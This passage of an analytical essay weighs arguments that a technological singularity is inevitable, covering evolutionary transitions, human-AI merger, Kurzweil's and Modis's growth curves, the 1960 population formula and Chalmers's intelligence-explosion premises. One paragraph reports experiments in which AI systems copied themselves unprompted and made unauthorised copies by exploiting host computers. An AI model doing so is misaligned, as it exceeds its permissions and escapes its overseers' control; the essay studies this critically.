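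A process can also have a direction without having a goal, as when a cup of tea cools. The astrophysicist Chaisson (2014) takes this view of evolution in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*. He measures a system's complexity by the energy that flows through each gram of it every second. Converted to watts per kilogram, his figures are at most 0.01 for stars and galaxies, 0.1 to 10 for plants and animals, and about 50 for modern society. Chaisson calls evolution "unceasing, uncaring, and unpredictable", yet he also thinks new forms of complexity seem inevitable, and that some may eventually supplant humanity.

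Chaisson's measure also gives about 10,000 watts per kilogram for a military jet, some 200 times the figure for society. He accepts that such machines may be more complex than people but does not claim they are more intelligent. The trend he describes is therefore weak evidence for greater-than-human intelligence. The energy figures for many systems also follow S-curves, according to Chaisson, and he sees signs of levelling off in engines, aircraft and perhaps society as a whole.

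We also can't infer how likely the next transition is from the fact that all the earlier ones happened in our own ancestry, because we would see this whether they were likely or extremely unlikely. Suppose that reaching a species capable of asking these questions takes five transitions. If each has a 10 percent chance of happening on a suitable planet, one such planet in 100,000 gets through all five. If each is nearly certain, almost every such planet does. In either case, observers would find that all five had happened in their own past.

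Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same result, is better evidence, because lineages outside our own ancestry didn't have to succeed for us to exist. Biologists usually estimate that multicellularity evolved independently at least 25 times, and that complex bodies evolved in about half a dozen groups, including land plants and brown algae. Colonies with sterile workers evolved separately in termites, ants, several groups of bees and wasps, some shrimps and the mole-rats. Once the building blocks exist, some new levels of organisation seem to evolve readily.

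Other transitions have no known repeat. All complex cells seem to descend from one merger, and only humans have full language. These steps were not necessarily improbable. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* suggests that they may have had to wait for suitable conditions on the Earth's surface. But convergence gives no evidence that they were likely. A singularity would have no precedent in any lineage, so the examples of termites and algae help little in estimating its probability.

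Biologists also cannot rerun the history of life to find out. Bartsev (2026), in *Functional symmetry and reproducibility of the evolutionary process*, considers it infeasible to collect many outcomes from real organisms, and warns that complex computer models are hard to interpret because their results depend on so many settings. Researchers can replay transitions with digital organisms, but they set up part of what they hope to see. In *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, for example, cells had a ready-made way to mark out groups of relatives. Such experiments are more useful for learning what helps a transition happen than for estimating how often one would happen unaided.

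How strong the pattern looks also depends on who draws up the list. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) count five major transitions in animal nervous systems alone, choosing changes that opened up new kinds of cognition for evolution to explore. Chaisson's milestones include the formation of stars and galaxies. A botanist might choose photosynthesis, the move onto land, wood, seeds and flowers. These are all real and important, but they don't suggest that computers come next.

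Advocates can answer that most independent lists include the origin of life, complex cells and multicellular bodies, and that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry worked from a definition rather than their own sense of what mattered. That is true, but their definition does not support the idea that evolution progresses towards intelligence. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* stresses that treating the major transitions as milestones on the way to human intelligence is a category error.

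### Does technology continue evolution?

Technology resembles evolution in that tools vary, people copy the ones that work, and useful features accumulate. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, gives the example of hammers, whose design changes in response to how people use them and whose quality can affect their owners' survival. The main difference is that people pass on improvements they have learned or worked out, whereas organisms mostly have to wait for helpful mutations. Technology can therefore change far faster than bodies do.

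But something can be part of an evolutionary process without being a new level of organisation. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) describes how tools, language and cultural practices have reshaped human evolution without producing any new evolutionary individual. If technology continues evolution in the way hammers did, it could do so for a very long time without a transition.

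Technology also has designers, who can decline to build something, an option bacteria did not have. John Stewart, who believes in an evolutionary transition, makes this difference central to his account in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009). He describes a shift from natural selection to "intentional evolution", in which intelligent organisms deliberately set out to advance the process. He thinks humanity is entering the early stages, but he writes about what follows "if humanity goes on to complete" the transition. If people must choose to complete it, it is not inevitable in the sense of happening whatever they choose. Erden similarly holds that the degree of human control over self-improving AI will be "more of a choice rather than an inevitability", provided that engineers build systems whose inner structure people can understand.

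Defenders of the evolutionary view reply that no one person designs technology as a whole. Nobody planned the English language or the modern city, and an inventor who declines to build something may leave the work to a rival. But the evolutionary premise needs a separate political and economic argument about how far competition removes people's choice. Without it, the claim that technology continues evolution describes how technology has developed so far and leaves open whether people could stop.

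Szathmáry's work with Müller and Steels concerns "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract of their 2026 paper, which The Living Library reproduces, separates "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls. Breeders can halt the technology, and the comparison with natural evolution is much closer once they have lost control.

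Szathmáry, a founder of the theory of major transitions, thinks the loss of control would itself be the transition. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, quotes him as warning that "if we fail to act", a new major transition may follow in which evolvable AI replaces or at least dominates humans. He thinks this may happen soon but that people can prevent it. The researchers want complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

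### Are the conditions for a new individual present?

It is easy to argue that AI already meets the broad definition, because it stores and passes on information in a new way. But so did writing, printing and the internet. If these all count, new levels of organisation are not rare and do not necessarily start a singularity. The strict definition is harder to meet because it requires humans and AI to vary, reproduce and inherit together as one unit. In past transitions, the parts also lost the ability to reproduce alone.

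An experiment in Rainey's 2023 paper shows how this could begin. The researchers put equal numbers of two kinds of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green, into each of 60 small wells. An even mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and started two new ones from each of the rest, using about 100 cells for each new community. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green cells took over every community within 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, the mixture persisted, even though green cells still grew faster.

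The bacteria had no way of working together at the start. A rule imposed from outside made the community a unit of selection. Rainey expects that if such a rule stayed in force long enough, selection would favour mutants that kept the mixture stable by themselves, and the communities would eventually no longer need the rule. The experiment did not run to that stage, though mathematical models support his prediction.

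Rainey thinks a similar rule could bind people to AI. If the law required everyone to have a personal AI device, and parents to copy the contents of theirs onto their child's, pairs of a person and an AI would vary, reproduce and pass on their joint traits, so selection could act on the pair. Rainey calls this "imminently realizable" because parents already hand down phones with their applications. He considers a human version of a beehive, with a single breeding lineage, far less likely.

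People would not lose the ability to reproduce without AI, at least for a very long time. Someone who relies on an AI for every decision can still have children without it. The experiment's 35 rounds took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations take about a thousand years. The arrangement might begin soon, but natural selection could not make human reproduction depend on AI within a historically brief period. A government could impose the dependence faster by allowing only people with a particular AI to have children, a case Rainey also discusses. But people could repeal such a law, whereas nobody could undo the merger that produced mitochondria.

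The question is odder for AI, since an AI device has never reproduced on its own and so has no independence to lose. The 2026 paper addresses this by proposing an "autogenic" transition, in which the new component arises within a lineage instead of joining it from outside. The paper describes three routes. AI that persists without reproducing could change which people thrive, but Rainey places it largely outside full individuality. AI lineages that copy themselves could form partnerships with humans, as microbes do with their hosts. AI that children inherit from their parents is the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Rainey calls the whole analysis speculative.

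Biologists disagree about whether evolution by natural selection requires reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* presents a computer model in which units sustain Darwinian evolution by altering their surroundings, although none of them reproduces. If this also happens outside the model, persistent AI systems might matter more in evolution than Rainey allows. But the looser the requirement, the less AI has in common with chromosomes and mitochondria, and the less we can learn about it from their history.

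Companies may provide a faster route, one that takes years instead of centuries. The 2026 paper describes a hypothetical firm that encodes its routines, training methods and decisions in portable AI. The firm could copy this AI into a new setting and recruit new staff there, creating a firm that resembles its parent. Market competition would then select among firms and their AI, and firms would keep the employees who complied best. Schönfeldt discusses such organisations in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, but concedes that it remains unclear how humans and self-copying AI could come under such selection. The firm would control its employees' work but not their reproduction.

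Copying may not stay under human control either. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They acknowledge that this replication is not yet a result of evolution, but argue that it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is.

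The evidence so far fits both positions. A system that can copy itself has one ingredient of Darwinian evolution, but it also needs heritable differences that affect which copies spread. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a reproducible way to decide when a deployed system has acquired enough of these ingredients. There is no agreed measure of this kind, so the claim that the conditions for a new level are now present is a judgement that reasonable specialists dispute.

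### Replacement, merger or coexistence

Szathmáry fears that AI will replace people, but replacement is the outcome that fits the theory of major transitions least well. Rainey compares the spread of one human society at another's expense to the replacement of red squirrels by grey ones in parts of the United Kingdom. This is ordinary competition, in which no larger individual forms. If AI displaced people in the same way, the change would count as a major transition only under the broad definition, or if the AI systems themselves combined into something new. It could still be a disastrous singularity without being a major transition.

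Merger fits better, and some of its advocates say it has already begun. *Instrumental succession* argues that language models are built from human thought, so developing them is an early stage of a merger between biological and digital minds. Under the strict definition, that is only a close relationship. Kurzweil's fifth epoch would go further by connecting technology to the brain, but a person with an enhanced brain would still be a single organism with children of their own. *Cognition spaces* (2026) comes closer to the biologists' meaning. It suggests that pairs of humans and AI could become a new unit of selection through the spread of ideas, which language models now recombine on a large scale. According to the paper, this would happen only over long periods and under pressures "increasingly opaque to human values".

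Some partners in biological mergers have fared worse than the word "merger" suggests. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reproduces the opening of a paper by Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg, who consider the complex cell a particularly instructive precedent. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. In one future described in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would be the centre for information. Rainey (2026) spells out the implication that humans could end up in the position of the mitochondria, and that having created the AI would not protect them.

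Hochberg is calmer about this, saying that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in many great transitions the parts lost their autonomy but more complex and stable forms of life emerged. He is judging the result for the whole, but people would experience the change as its parts. Becoming inseparable does not prove that both partners gained. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* reports that nobody has demonstrated an energy gain for either partner compared with its life before the association. The merged individual also need not have a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a human–AI composite could have some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation to become a cognitive one.

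Chaisson regards the singularity as real and approaching, but as only one of many milestones, no more fundamental than the origin of life or of multicellular organisms. He expects coexistence, arguing that earlier milestones ended that way rather than in dominance. Galaxies did not disappear when stars formed, and plants and animals adapted in ways that benefited each other. He suggests that people might become more like machines, and machines more like people, without either merging with or dominating the other.

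Chaisson's examples of coexistence are selective. Galaxies contain their stars and don't compete with them for resources. When living things have needed the same resources, one side has often fared worse, and Chaisson himself writes that evolution has "few winners and mostly losers". Bacteria survived the rise of animals partly because animals couldn't live without them, but many of the large mammals that lived alongside early humans died out. Coexistence therefore depends on whether the newcomers need what people provide, or at least don't compete for what people need.

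Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum, researchers at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, imagine coexistence on a larger scale. *A World of Views* (2014) describes a future in which many different intelligences develop by interacting, each with its own way of understanding the world, and no single mind or goal is in charge. In Turchin's scheme, by contrast, a new controller appears above the existing systems. The future Veitas and Weinbaum describe resembles an ecosystem more than an organism, so it would not be a transition in the strict sense, though it could still transform human life. It is uncertain whether people would have much influence in such a world, because an ecosystem can contain thousands of species and leave little room for any one of them.

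## The argument from accelerating change

Nothing in the history of life requires the next transition to be quick. Advocates of inevitability use a separate argument to claim that it will be. They say progress has accelerated along a regular curve for as long as anyone can trace it, and that if the curve continues, change will be fast enough within a few decades to transform human life. This argument works only if the curve has the right shape and there is a reason to expect it to continue.

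### Three curves that look alike at first

A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by a fixed percentage every year, so each doubling takes as long as the last. It grows hyperbolically if that percentage rises in proportion to the quantity itself. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If the first takes 50 years, the next take 25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 100 years.

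Logistic growth starts out like exponential growth but levels off at a ceiling. As Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, explains, its speed is proportional both to the growth so far and to the growth still to come. The formula is

X = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. In the table, all three curves start at 100 and at first grow by 1 percent a year.

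| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic, with a ceiling of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 111 | 111 | 110 |
| 50 | 165 | 200 | 157 |
| 90 | 246 | 1,000 | 210 |
| 99 | 269 | 10,000 | 222 |
| 100 | 272 | infinite | 223 |
| 200 | 739 | no value | 331 |

After ten years, nobody could use ordinary data to tell these curves apart. According to Modis, an S-curve that has reached 13 percent of its ceiling differs by only 15 percent from the exponential it resembled at the start. Before that point, a good exponential fit is compatible with a ceiling eight times today's level or eight million times today's level.

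### Kurzweil's derivation

Kurzweil extrapolates from past data and explains the growth by arguing that each generation of tools helps people design the next. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he expresses this as a small model with two quantities: V, the computing power that a given sum of money buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers.

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = aW.
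2. Knowledge accumulates, and the amount added each year is proportional to computing power: dW/dt = bV.
3. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW.

A quantity that grows in proportion to its size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(abt), and V grows at the same exponential rate. If ab is 0.35 per year, both double about every two years for as long as the assumptions hold.

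Because the model never produces infinity, Kurzweil predicts only a surge. He describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of the curve, but an exponential curve has no vertical phase. Modis points out that the "knee" where the curve seems to shoot upwards moves when one rescales the vertical axis and disappears on a logarithmic axis.

Kurzweil also noticed that his data grew faster than the model. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. So he added spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially too. Knowledge then grows as dW/dt = abNW. With N = e^(gt), the solution is

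W = W₀ · exp[(ab/g)(e^(gt) − 1)],

a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The solution Kurzweil prints has t twice in the exponent, which makes it an exponential of t², a slower curve. The formula he fits to the data is a true double exponential.) Under that formula, the doubling time shrinks from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 4 months in 2100. It never reaches zero, so there is still no date at which computing power becomes infinite.

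The fitted formula also counts against the model behind it. In the model, the growth rate of computing power rises in proportion to spending. The fitted growth rate rose 3.4-fold over the twentieth century, but spending rose far more. In his exchange with More, Kurzweil put spending at about a trillion dollars a year, whereas in 1900 there was little to buy except mechanical calculators and punched-card machines. The model and the fit agree only if each calculation added much less to knowledge in 2000 than in 1900, and the derivation doesn't include such a fall in research productivity.

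The roboticist Hans Moravec objected from the other side, telling Kurzweil in 1999 that independent inventions multiply each other's effects. An algorithm that halves the work and a chip that doubles the speed together give a fourfold gain, so V should grow exponentially with W, and the equations do then reach infinity at a finite date. Moravec conceded that new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and the two men agreed that the truth lay between their assumptions. Kurzweil concluded that whether the singularity is infinite growth or only very fast growth depends on "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions".

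Suppose knowledge, W, starts at 1 and grows as dW/dt = 0.1 × W^p, with t in years. Kurzweil's model is the case p = 1. After ten years, W is 2.6 if p is 0.9, 2.7 if p is 1, and 2.9 if p is 1.1. After a hundred years, it is 1,024 if p is 0.9, about 22,000 if p is 1, and infinite if p is 1.1. No history of technology is exact enough to distinguish these values of p, yet the long-range forecast depends on them.

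People who quote Kurzweil often confuse exponential growth with hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at a fixed date. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, takes literally the claim that progress will double again in fourteen years, then in seven, "and so on", and calls the result absurd. If every period is half as long as the last, they add up to 28 years, and progress becomes infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil's own rule has the rate of progress doubling about every decade. Starting in 2000, twenty years' worth of progress at the 2000 rate would then take about 12.5 years, the next twenty 6.6, the next 4.5 and the next 3.4. These periods also shrink, but more and more slowly, and their total has no limit. Bess's objection therefore applies to hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil's wording suggests but his formula does not produce.

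### The cascade of S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially for long. He argues that each paradigm, his word for one way of solving a problem, follows an S-curve. When it nears its ceiling, people find another, and the chain of S-curves forms one continuing exponential. Fisher and Severini add that in his account each S-curve is steeper than the last. He counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

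Kurzweil has a good answer to critics who say that every exponential trend must end because some resource runs out, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. He argues that an evolutionary process draws on its own earlier results and on the variety of its surroundings. In technology, that variety comes from human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit, but doesn't think it will matter this century.

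His answer explains why people look for a successor, but not why one must exist. Computing has had four handovers, all successful. Knowing only that, Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a chance from a run of successes, would put the next handover at 5 in 6 and the next five in a row at only 1 in 2. Computing is also the example people pick because its growth has lasted. Passenger transport went from horses to trains to propeller aircraft to jets, and an observer in 1960 could have drawn a similar cascade. But airliners still cruise at about 900 kilometres an hour, as they did then. Concorde flew twice as fast for 27 years and has no successor in service.

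### Plotting the milestones of history

Kurzweil's best-known chart, the "countdown to singularity" in *The Singularity Is Near*, plots major events from cosmic, biological and human history together. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event, both in powers of ten. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

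Some of Kurzweil's milestone data came from his critic Modis. Modis says he collected 302 events from fifteen timelines, such as Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, and grouped the ones that clustered together into 28 "canonical" milestones, from the big bang to the internet. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the change it brought multiplied by the wait until the next. On these assumptions, the change each milestone brought is inversely proportional to the wait that followed it.

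Modis acknowledges the weaknesses in his data. Only twelve of the timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the data came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet.

To fit a hyperbola, one converts each gap between milestones into a rate, so that a wait of 50 years counts as 0.02 events a year, and then finds the constant A and the date t* that bring A/(t* − t) closest to those rates. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024) gives the results for two lists. The fitted rate is 2.054/(2029 − t) for the canonical milestones and 1.886/(2027 − t) for a list of "biological phase transitions" associated with the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. In the canonical fit, the wait for the next milestone is always about half the time left until 2029. In Modis's table,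 for instance, writing appears 4,907 years ago and democracy 2,437, the steam engine 223 and modern physics 100.

The economic historian Graeme Snooks had proposed a similar rule in the 1990s, in which each great wave of life lasts about a third as long as the one before. Any such rule gives a finite date, because intervals that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total. But the date need not mark a singularity. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run social change who reanalysed both lists, interprets it as a turning point after which the pace of change will probably slow.

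A much simpler habit of choosing events would produce the same line. Suppose a historian lists one event for each power of ten: 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each nine-tenths of the time remaining until the present, so the points fit a hyperbola perfectly, and its singular date is the day the historian drew up the list. Someone with the same habit in the year 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500. People do remember the past roughly like this, since recent events seem numerous and important while distant ones merge or leave no record. Modis concedes that such fading would be enough by itself to explain the pattern. A woman once wanted him to add Facebook to his list because she considered it as important as the internet, and he wonders whether anyone will have heard of either in a thousand years.

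The two lists agree within two years, as a defender can point out, but this is weak evidence because the lists share biases. People of the same era drew up both, and their memories of the past fade in the same way. A fairer test is to check what the fit predicted for the years after the last canonical milestone, which is dated 1995. The formula that points to 2029 puts the next milestones in about 2012, 2020 and 2024, and another in the summer of 2026.

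Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, uses his own exponential fit, which predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and finds that none arrived. He counts many small milestones since 1995 but none comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. An enthusiast could nominate the neural networks that transformed image recognition in 2012 and the mRNA vaccines of 2020. Each judgement suits the theory of the person making it. Until someone fixes in advance what counts as a milestone, no outcome can contradict the plots, so they are poor evidence.

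Bellina and colleagues do supply a mechanism. Like Erden, they derive acceleration from the recombination of existing components, with a fixed set of weights that determines how many combinations succeed. Ten elements have 1,023 possible combinations and twenty have more than a million, so growth leads to faster growth, and the rate of new events follows a hyperbola. In the fit to the canonical milestones, each milestone raises the rate of the next by about two-thirds. But the model reaches infinity only when they treat time and the number of elements as continuous. If they compute it in steps, each step ends with a finite number of elements, and another step always follows. For this reason, they warn against using the fitted values for long-range prediction.

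The same paper contains a more direct record of invention. The number of US patents rose very fast until about 1860 and has grown exponentially since. Patent counts are also imperfect, because laws and business habits change, but they come from official records rather than memory, and they show no hyperbolic growth in the twentieth century.

### The population formula of 1960

The hyperbola that researchers have checked most thoroughly describes people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found that they fitted

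N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The formula reaches infinity at 2026.87, and they titled their paper with the date: "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" explains this growth by treating humans, who can communicate, as a coalition playing against nature. Crowding slows growth in most species, but more people make a stronger coalition with better technology, so the growth rate per person rises with the population. The paper's formula typically deviates from its data by about 7 percent. The paper also calculates that Charlemagne could have used the method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

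| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| Early October 2026 | 1,700 | 8.3 |

The formula did well for more than thirty years. Umpleby reported in *Science* in 1987, in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", that the population was running ahead of it. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found this still true in 1994, halfway to the date. But the growth rate had peaked in 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, dates the start of the departure from the formula to around 1950 and says that it began with a small boost. That boost hid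 the slowdown, because a population that has got ahead of a curve stays ahead for a while after its growth starts to falter. Comparing only totals would have made the formula seem reliable for two decades after it had stopped working.

The formula failed because it assumed that growth per person would keep rising with population. It required growth of about 1.5 percent a year in 1960 and 14 percent in 2020, but actual growth peaked at about 2 percent and is now below 1 percent. Technology kept improving and death rates fell, but parents chose to have fewer children. Modis argues that rising living standards offered people things they preferred to having more children. Governments played a smaller part, since only China imposed nationwide birth control by law. Modis's explanation is better than the one in *End of the world in 2026?*, which attributes the failure to the formula's lack of a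 resource limit. Resources may well limit population one day, but food shortages did not cause this slowdown.

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought it would take a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to bring families down to just above two children. Nobody built one, yet the world average is now about 2.2 births per woman. A trend that had held for two thousand years ended because hundreds of millions of couples decided, for their own reasons, to have fewer children. This is a problem for strong inevitability, which requires that choices make no difference, and equally for the view that only a government could interrupt a trend.

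The paper also describes its forecast as cautious because it extrapolates only 4 percent beyond the last observation. That is not reassuring on a hyperbola, because the formula puts almost all the growth of two millennia into the 68 years from 1958 to 2026.

The data never fixed the date firmly. Nielsen's fit gives 2037, and Johansen and Sornette, who used economic output as well as population, give 2052, plus or minus ten years. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a date near 2100 also fits reasonably well with a slightly different exponent. Forecasters who expect a singularity around 2027 or 2029 sometimes treat the population formula as converging evidence. Bellina and colleagues object that the curves describe different processes. In the population formula, the number of people goes to infinity along a hyperbola, whereas in the milestone fits only the rate of new milestones does, and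 their total number grows much more slowly.

*Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* gives advocates their best defence. It argues that hyperbolic growth was never sustainable for population but may have shifted to "human potential", so that technology now makes people more capable instead of more numerous. This is plausible as history, since schooling, health and income have all improved enormously. But it is weak support for a forecast unless someone specifies beforehand what the new quantity is and how to measure it. Otherwise, advocates can apply the hyperbola to a new quantity whenever an old one slows down.

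### Modis against Kurzweil

Modis and Kurzweil use many of the same milestones but reach opposite forecasts. Modis fitted an S-curve to the milestones, and it fit slightly better than an exponential. On his curve, the rate of change peaked in the 1990s, and the next milestones are due in about 2033, 2078 and 2146. He thinks people born in the 1940s will have seen more change than anyone before or after them.

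His main argument is that all natural growth follows S-curves, including the chains of S-curves that Kurzweil relies on. Small S-curves add up to a larger one with its own ceiling. Italian railways, for example, spread in three waves within one overall S-curve. Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, adds that a lull separates each curve from the next and gives society time to adjust, whereas Kurzweil's exponential has only slight ripples.

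Modis also tried to estimate the ceilings. He argued that a process that has achieved less than a tenth of its potential cannot seriously affect society. He compared it to a seedling less than a tenth of the tree's final height, which rabbits can eat and larger animals can trample. By this rule, if computing already matters, its final level can be at most about 14 times its present one. The rule is the weak point of the argument, because computers had already reorganised banks, airlines and armies by 1980, and their power per dollar has since grown far more than a millionfold.

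His method has had successes. Using data up to 1988, he projected that AIDS deaths in the United States would level off at about 2.3 percent of all deaths in the 1990s, and later figures confirmed this. Other forecasters' projections ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. His clearest failure was his forecast of internet use. In 2005 he concluded that use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72 percent of the population, that it would not go much above 67 percent in the European Union, and that it would stop at 33 percent in the rest of the world within ten years. Use in the United States later passed 90 percent, and about two-thirds of the world's people are now online.

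Other forecasts he made from S-curves were also wrong. He expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013, but the economy grew faster in the following decade than in the previous one, which had included a financial crisis. He also expected each version of Windows to have a shorter life than the last, as the technology neared exhaustion. Windows 10 then lasted more than six years before its successor appeared, longer than Windows XP, which he had taken for the peak.

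These forecasts missed for the same reason. An S-curve fitted to early or middle data implies a ceiling, but that ceiling applies only to the current form of what is being measured. In 2005, using the internet mostly meant sitting at a desk with a computer, and smartphones then opened a much larger market. Modis can reply that a new S-curve began, and he did say that one would follow after a lull of about ten years. But he criticises Kurzweil for the same reasoning, in which exponential growth continues because a new S-curve starts whenever an old one ends.

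Population is the starkest example of how much a logistic fit depends on the period it covers. The S-curve Modis fitted to data from 1900 to 2009 flattens out this century, but his fit to data since the time of Christ gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in about 2700. He says a forecast so far ahead is more appropriate to fiction.

Modis's complaint about method is stronger. In *The Singularity Myth*, he says that Kurzweil neglects precise definitions and estimates of uncertainty. Kurzweil had judged American economic growth to be exponential because a straight line on a logarithmic scale correlated well with the data. Modis replies that two quite different curves can correlate almost perfectly, and that an S-curve fitted the data about three times better on a stricter test. But the S-curve's forecast was wrong, which should make both men more cautious about forecasting from a fitted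 curve.

### What a trend can establish without a mechanism

A long trend is good evidence about the near future. If computing has become cheaper every year for a century, it will probably be cheaper next year, and the burden of proof lies on anyone who expects a sudden stop. The trend is weaker evidence about the distant future, because curves that fit the past data about equally well diverge later. An argument that begins "if the trend continues" does not support strong inevitability, because whether the trend will continue is the question.

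Kurzweil's defenders can reply that a singularity doesn't require infinite growth or any particular curve. An S-curve would be enough if it rose quickly and its ceiling lay well above the human level. Proving that growth must end somewhere therefore doesn't show that it will end too soon for a singularity. The defenders are right about this, so the dispute is about where the ceiling lies. Neither side has a reliable way to estimate that, since the estimates from Modis's method have been poor and Kurzweil has no method for making them.

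The reply still needs a link between cheap computing and intelligence. Kurzweil calls the hardware "necessary but not sufficient", because intelligence also depends on the system's organisation and content, which he calls the software of intelligence. He expected people to develop that software largely by copying the design of the brain. A price trend for calculations can show when the hardware will be affordable, but not when, or whether, anyone will develop the software.

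Longer forecasts would be justified by a mechanism that we can check independently of the curve. Kurzweil's mechanism is that knowledge produces better tools, which in turn produce more knowledge. This feedback is real, but it has always depended on people to understand the new tools, think of uses for them and find the money. For most of history, the number of people able to do this grew with the population, so growth in population and growth in knowledge reinforced each other. Population growth has now slowed, and most countries with large research budgets have birth rates too low to replace their populations. They can still train a larger share of their people as researchers, but that share cannot rise forever. For the acceleration to last, something other than people would eventually have to do the research.

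## The argument from AI that improves AI

If machines did the research, the pace of discovery would no longer depend on how many researchers countries can train. The second main argument for inevitability starts from this possibility and needs no historical curve. The argument is that a machine better than people at designing intelligent machines will design an even better one, which will do the same.

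### From "better" to "explosion"

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) begins with Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that an intelligence explosion would therefore "unquestionably" follow. The first claim is true by definition, because Good's machine surpasses every person in every intellectual activity, including design. Chalmers adds that if people designed the first such machine, a machine better at design than they are can build something better than itself. However, Good compares the machine with individual people, while laboratories employ thousands. A machine that beat each researcher separately might not beat all of them together, although many copies of it might.

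Each machine could design a better one without causing an intelligence explosion, because the improvements could shrink. Chalmers imagines a 10 percent gain that leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The improvements continue forever, but no machine becomes more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the starting machine. If every gain were 10 percent, 49 generations would produce a hundredfold increase.

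### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguishes AI (at least as intelligent as an average person), AI+ (more intelligent than any person) and AI++, or superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.

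Chalmers qualifies each premise with the words "absent defeaters", to allow for events that would interrupt the process. He concludes, with the same qualification, that superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries at most.

Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The brain also appears to be a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Some philosophers object that such a simulation might not really think. Chalmers answers that systems with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. His evolutionary reason is weaker if human intelligence arose through extraordinary luck, which we can't rule out from our own evolutionary history.

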